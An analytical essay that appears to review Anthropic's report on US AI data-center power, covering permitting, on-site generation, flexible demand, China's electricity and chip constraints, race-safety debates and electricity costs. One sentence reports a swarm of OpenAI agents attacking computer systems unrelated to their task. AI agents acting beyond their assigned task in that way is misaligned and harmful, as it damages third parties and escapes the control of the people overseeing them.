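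FERC, the Interior Department and other agencies still have to write the rules to implement the permitting act. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects a dispute over which projects benefit, because Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the four main negotiators, wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support. The act protects permits that agencies have already issued, a priority for renewable developers whose projects the administration had obstructed.

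None of this can do much to meet the report's 2028 target. Anthropic wanted the main reviews finished by June 2026, but Trump signed the act nearly six months later. If an agency began a one-year review in January 2027 and construction then took two years, the data center would open in early 2030.

On the rough estimates above, American AI data centers added 10 to 15 GW in 2026, before most of these measures could have had any effect. Developers found enough sites and power under the old rules to stay near the path to 50 GW, which counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's warning. However, Epoch AI listed no 5 GW training site under construction. Slow approvals may have prevented one, or companies may not have wanted one.

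### Could a large site generate its own power?

Anthropic doubted that a developer could build 5 GW of generation next to a data center by 2028. The largest American nuclear plants produce less than that, and new reactors would take too long to build. Gas plants are faster to build, but Anthropic cited one of about 750 MW that took 26 months from groundbreaking to operation, and a 5 GW site would need nearly seven plants of that size.

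On-site gas has since become much more common than that judgment might suggest. BloombergNEF has counted 124 GW of announced on-site gas plants. Elon Musk's xAI had as many as 35 gas turbines, totaling about 420 MW, at its first Memphis data center by spring 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. Using many small turbines let xAI avoid waiting for one large plant, though the law center objected that the company lacked air permits for them.

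Anthropic's narrow claim still looks right. A 5 GW site running entirely on its own power is very unlikely by 2028, since even Fairwater, the biggest site on Epoch AI's November list, should need only around 3 GW then. But much of the demand can go to smaller sites, and on-site gas is already a practical way to start a site of a few hundred megawatts before its grid connection is ready.

### Could flexible demand speed up connections?

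Anthropic suggested that utilities connect industrial projects sooner if they agreed to use less electricity on days of peak demand. It gave the idea one line and no figures, although a good estimate of its potential already existed.

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of its capacity sits unused the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University studied 22 regional power systems that cover about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. They calculated how much constant new demand these systems could accept without exceeding their past peaks, if the new users cut back whenever the total would otherwise go over.

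The estimate was 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum annual consumption. That equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year, though the cuts would mostly be partial and spread over more hours. They would last 1.7 hours on average, and at least half of the new demand could keep running in nearly 90 percent of the affected hours. Giving up 0.5 percent would make room for 98 GW, and 1 percent for 126 GW.

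All three totals exceed Anthropic's 50 GW, but they are upper estimates of what the grid could take. The Duke researchers compared total demand with past peaks and did not model bottlenecks on individual lines, which can prevent a region with spare power plants from delivering a gigawatt to a particular site. The 76 GW is also spread across the country, so it would help inference much more than it would help a single 5 GW training center.

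Data centers also have to be able to cut their power use. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI used software that slowed or paused jobs that could wait. It reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours during a period of high demand, while keeping the computing work within agreed performance limits. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including overheads, the whole cluster would draw about 0.36 MW, so a 5 GW site would draw roughly 14,000 times as much. Batteries and backup generators can also reduce demand on the grid without slowing the computing, and Anthropic had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to relax its limits on running those generators outside emergencies.

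The remaining obstacle is the terms on which large users would accept less guaranteed power. In June 2026 FERC encouraged grid operators to offer these users a voluntary service, with less guaranteed power in return for using less of the grid. PJM's rejected plan would have imposed cuts on users that did not bring new generation, and FERC found that it might be discriminatory. Several of the November proposals also address flexible demand, and FERC's decisions on them will determine how soon data centers in those regions can trade a few hours of power for an earlier connection.

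## Would more power keep the United States ahead of China, and at whose cost?

Anthropic's case for faster permits and grid connections rests largely on competition with China. It runs in four steps:

1. AI models become more capable, fairly predictably, as developers train them with more computing power.
2. More computing power takes more electricity.
3. China adds electricity much faster than the United States. Anthropic wrote that China brought more than 400 GW of generating capacity online in 2024, about ten times the American total, and that Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months.
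4. Unless the United States speeds up, it will lose its lead in AI, or American companies will build their data centers abroad.

The argument also assumes that the United States must keep its share of the world's data center power to stay ahead of China. Anthropic wrote that the country must "keep pace with global AI growth" to stay at the frontier, and it reached 50 GW by applying the American share of data center power to a world forecast. But if data centers in Europe and the Persian Gulf grew quickly, the American share would fall without China gaining anything.

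The 50 GW figure doesn't fit the assumption well either. It is 43 percent of RAND's world forecast, which would be too little to hold the present American share. If the United States can lead with a smaller share, Anthropic needs another reason for treating 50 GW as the minimum.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's. If that ratio assumed 50 GW of American capacity and the country built only 35 GW, the ratio would still be about six to one.

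Building data centers abroad is a separate problem from losing to China. An American company that builds one in an allied country still has the computing power, though the United States loses the jobs and some control over the site.

### How much power did China really add?

Anthropic took its Chinese figure from Climate Energy Finance, a research group. According to the group's numbers in the Delaware Valley Journal, China connected 429 GW of capacity in 2024, of which 83 percent was wind and solar and 54 GW was coal and gas. The total overstates the electricity available to data centers because wind and solar average well below their capacity. The table converts it to average output, assuming that new Chinese solar averages about 14 percent of capacity and wind about 24 percent, or 16 percent for the mix.

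| Source | Added in 2024 | Assumed average use of capacity | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 356 GW | 16% | 57 GW |
| Coal and gas | 54 GW | 50% | 27 GW |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | 19 GW | 50% | 10 GW |
| Total | 429 GW | 22% | 94 GW |

The same conversion also shrinks the American figure, which is a tenth of China's additions, or about 43 GW. If nine tenths of that was clean energy, as Representative Torres told Clark, and most of the clean energy was solar averaging a quarter of its capacity, the new American plants would average around 12 GW. China's lead would then be about eight to one, so the conversion changes Anthropic's ratio much less than it changes the 400 GW.

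Rising demand used most of the new Chinese power. China's National Energy Administration reported that electricity use rose 6.8 percent in 2024 to about 9,850 TWh. That increase of roughly 630 TWh averages 72 GW, which leaves about 22 GW of the 94. The remainder is sensitive to the assumptions, and coal plants could run harder if needed. Still, China has plenty of electricity for AI, since 22 GW is nearly three quarters of what all the world's AI chips would have needed at full power at the end of 2025.

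Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025).

### What limits China is chips

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips and could support a combined 286 MW of IT power. Three of the four appeared to be running.

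Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the Horinger site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the whole site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent.

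Weaker chips explain only part of the fourteenfold gap in computing power between Horinger and Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has 170 MW of IT power in operation. Colossus 2 had about 5.6 times as much in early November and did about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Horinger is behind mostly because it is smaller, which could in principle reflect a shortage of either chips or electricity.

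Evidence from the rest of the industry points to chips as China's constraint. In September, Shilov (2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, is building a site in Inner Mongolia that is meant to use gigawatt-scale power. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. That fits Epoch AI's finding that developers prefer Western chips for training because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

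Another site in Inner Mongolia has slightly more computing power than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, about 8 percent of Colossus 2, and projects that it will reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, and blames American export controls for blocking Huawei's main ways to grow. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including overheads, those chips would need 4.2 GW, about a fifth of the 22 GW that China had left over from a single year's construction. A decision about chip exports could therefore change the balance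 between the two countries much faster than building more power plants in China.

### Does power limit the United States?

American developers have the chips, so electricity matters more to them. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on the country's computing capacity. According to Works in Progress, the grid operator PJM failed to buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, and the Texas operator, ERCOT, forecast a power shortage for summer 2028.

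Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) makes the opposite case. American power supply barely grew for decades, but neither did demand, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat. That history doesn't show that the country is unable to build. Epoch assumes AI will need 100 GW by 2030 and looks for it in three places:

- **Gas:** Two manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030.
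- **Solar:** At the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, the country would install 200 GW in five years, which Epoch counts as only 40 GW of dependable supply for data centers.
- **Flexible demand:** Epoch cites the Duke estimate of 76 GW or more.

The United States could count on far less than the full 200 GW of gas power. American customers provided only 20 to 40 percent of those manufacturers' revenue, and grid planners count on about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity at peak. If the United States got the same share of the turbines, it could count on 32 to 64 GW at peak, and other industries want some of that. Gas and solar alone would therefore probably fall short of 100 GW, and flexible demand or higher turbine production would have to fill the gap. Anthropic's 50 GW is much easier to reach, since the country already has perhaps 30 to 35 GW.

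Epoch also argues that companies will pay whatever the power costs. In a frontier data center, the chips cost about ten times as much as the electricity, so a project would go ahead even if power prices tripled. Epoch expects power shortages to add months rather than years to construction.

A delay of months could still matter, because Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, estimates that the American lead in the best models is about nine months, up from three to six. But a late data center delays one site among many, and China has a worse shortage of its own. Parekh says China has stayed close to the frontier because its companies use smuggled Nvidia chips, rent Nvidia chips abroad, and have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, and extra American power would not prevent any of this.

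### Chip shortages could end sooner than power shortages

A defender of Anthropic could accept all this and still want to build more power capacity. China's chip shortage may ease, while a new transmission line takes ten years on average. If China solved its chip problem in 2030, it would already have the electricity, and the United States could not catch up quickly. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, think China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap with the United States.

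The forecasts for Huawei partly support this, though not by 2028. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times Huawei's usable supply in 2026 but only 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. That would offset most of Huawei's gain in memory, so Nvidia's overall advantage would fall by only about half. Huawei's main hope for better chips is stacking circuits vertically, and the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

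This is a good argument for long-distance lines and better supplies of transformers, which Anthropic put in the second half of its report. It is a weaker argument for the emergency measures meant to finish 5 GW training sites by 2028, when Chinese chips will probably still be scarce.

Anthropic also supports export controls, which were Clark's first recommendation to Congress. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company again urged tighter controls in July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) covered the Chinese government's hostile response. Export controls address China's actual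 bottleneck, so they do more for the American lead than power does, at least for now. They also weaken the case for hurrying, because the longer they hold, the less China can do with its electricity.

### Does racing make AI more dangerous?

Some AI safety researchers object to the goal itself. If advanced AI could escape human control, a national effort to build it faster leaves less time to make it safe, and each country's effort gives the other a reason to hurry.

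Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which its good practices push competitors to match them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that this pushes competitors to do the same.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for long enough without an agreement.

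Others doubt that there is anything to win in the AI race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance, and why models should matter more than manufacturing or alliances. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI has no finish line and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

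These critics were writing about Amodei's 2026 essays or about the race in general, but their objections also apply to *Build AI in America* because it takes the value of leading for granted. The report presents AI leadership as vital to security and prosperity, and doesn't discuss whether building faster could make AI less safe.

Amodei did discuss it later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued, in effect, that leading is necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, while "building it too fast is reckless". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and trying to coordinate with China. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems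 unrelated to their task.

Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he still wants to keep export controls during talks with China. He had earlier suggested limiting how much computing power companies could use for research on more capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that he now prefers to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards.

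Amodei's plan would not cap the number of data centers, so a country could follow it and still build 50 GW. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thought by late 2026 that the US lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the country can slow its best models on purpose and still stay ahead, a late power line is less of an emergency than Anthropic suggested. More computing power would still help, because a larger lead over China leaves more time for safety work.

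How the computers are used also matters. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from research on more capable models to safety research and serving customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on that research, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. The data centers would use about as much electricity, but more of it would go to inference, which further weakens the case for 5 GW training sites.

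### Who pays for the electricity?

A data center can raise other people's bills even when it pays for all the electricity it uses. A large site often needs new power lines and substations, and if the utility spreads their cost over all its customers, households pay part of it.

New demand can also raise the price of electricity itself. In a typical wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for everyone. Suppose 5 GW of data centers join a region that uses 100 GW, and the price rises from $40 to $44 per megawatt-hour. The data centers pay $220,000 an hour for their power, and the other customers together pay an extra $400,000 an hour for the same electricity as before. Long-term contracts reduce the effect, and new power plants can reverse it, but a region as short of capacity as PJM is vulnerable to such increases.

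Electricity is a small part of AI companies' costs, so they can bear higher prices much more easily than households can. That is why Epoch expects there to be enough power for AI, but it also puts everyone bidding against AI companies at a disadvantage.

In the report, Anthropic wrote that the government could keep electricity prices low through regulation and more generation. It added that federal approval of power lines would let officials charge developers for them instead of ratepayers. It did not estimate the effect on bills. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen object to making households pay for data centers, though their complaint is about construction across the industry, not this report in particular.

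Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher charges on its own electricity. It also said it would work to bring new generation online to match the data centers' needs. Until that generation is running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the price increases its demand causes.

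That covers both ways of raising bills, but the second promise is hard to check. The payment depends on an estimate of what prices would have been without Anthropic's data centers, and the company did not publish a method for making it. It set no deadline for the new generation. For capacity that it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was exploring ways to address the effect on prices. That exception could be large, since Anthropic uses Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns. The pledge also binds only Anthropic, while the 50 GW is for all AI companies. The permitting act that Trump signed in December has provisions to make data centers pay for grid upgrades, but they would not address the effect on market prices.

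On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Parekh notes that candidates who promised tougher rules for data centers also won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

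The voters were judging projects near their homes, but their objection applies directly to Anthropic's proposal to build data centers on federal land. That would bypass local zoning, where local opponents have the most power. Anthropic advised choosing sites with little effect on nearby communities, but a data center on federal land that connects to the regional grid can still raise electricity prices for the region's residents, who had no vote on the project.
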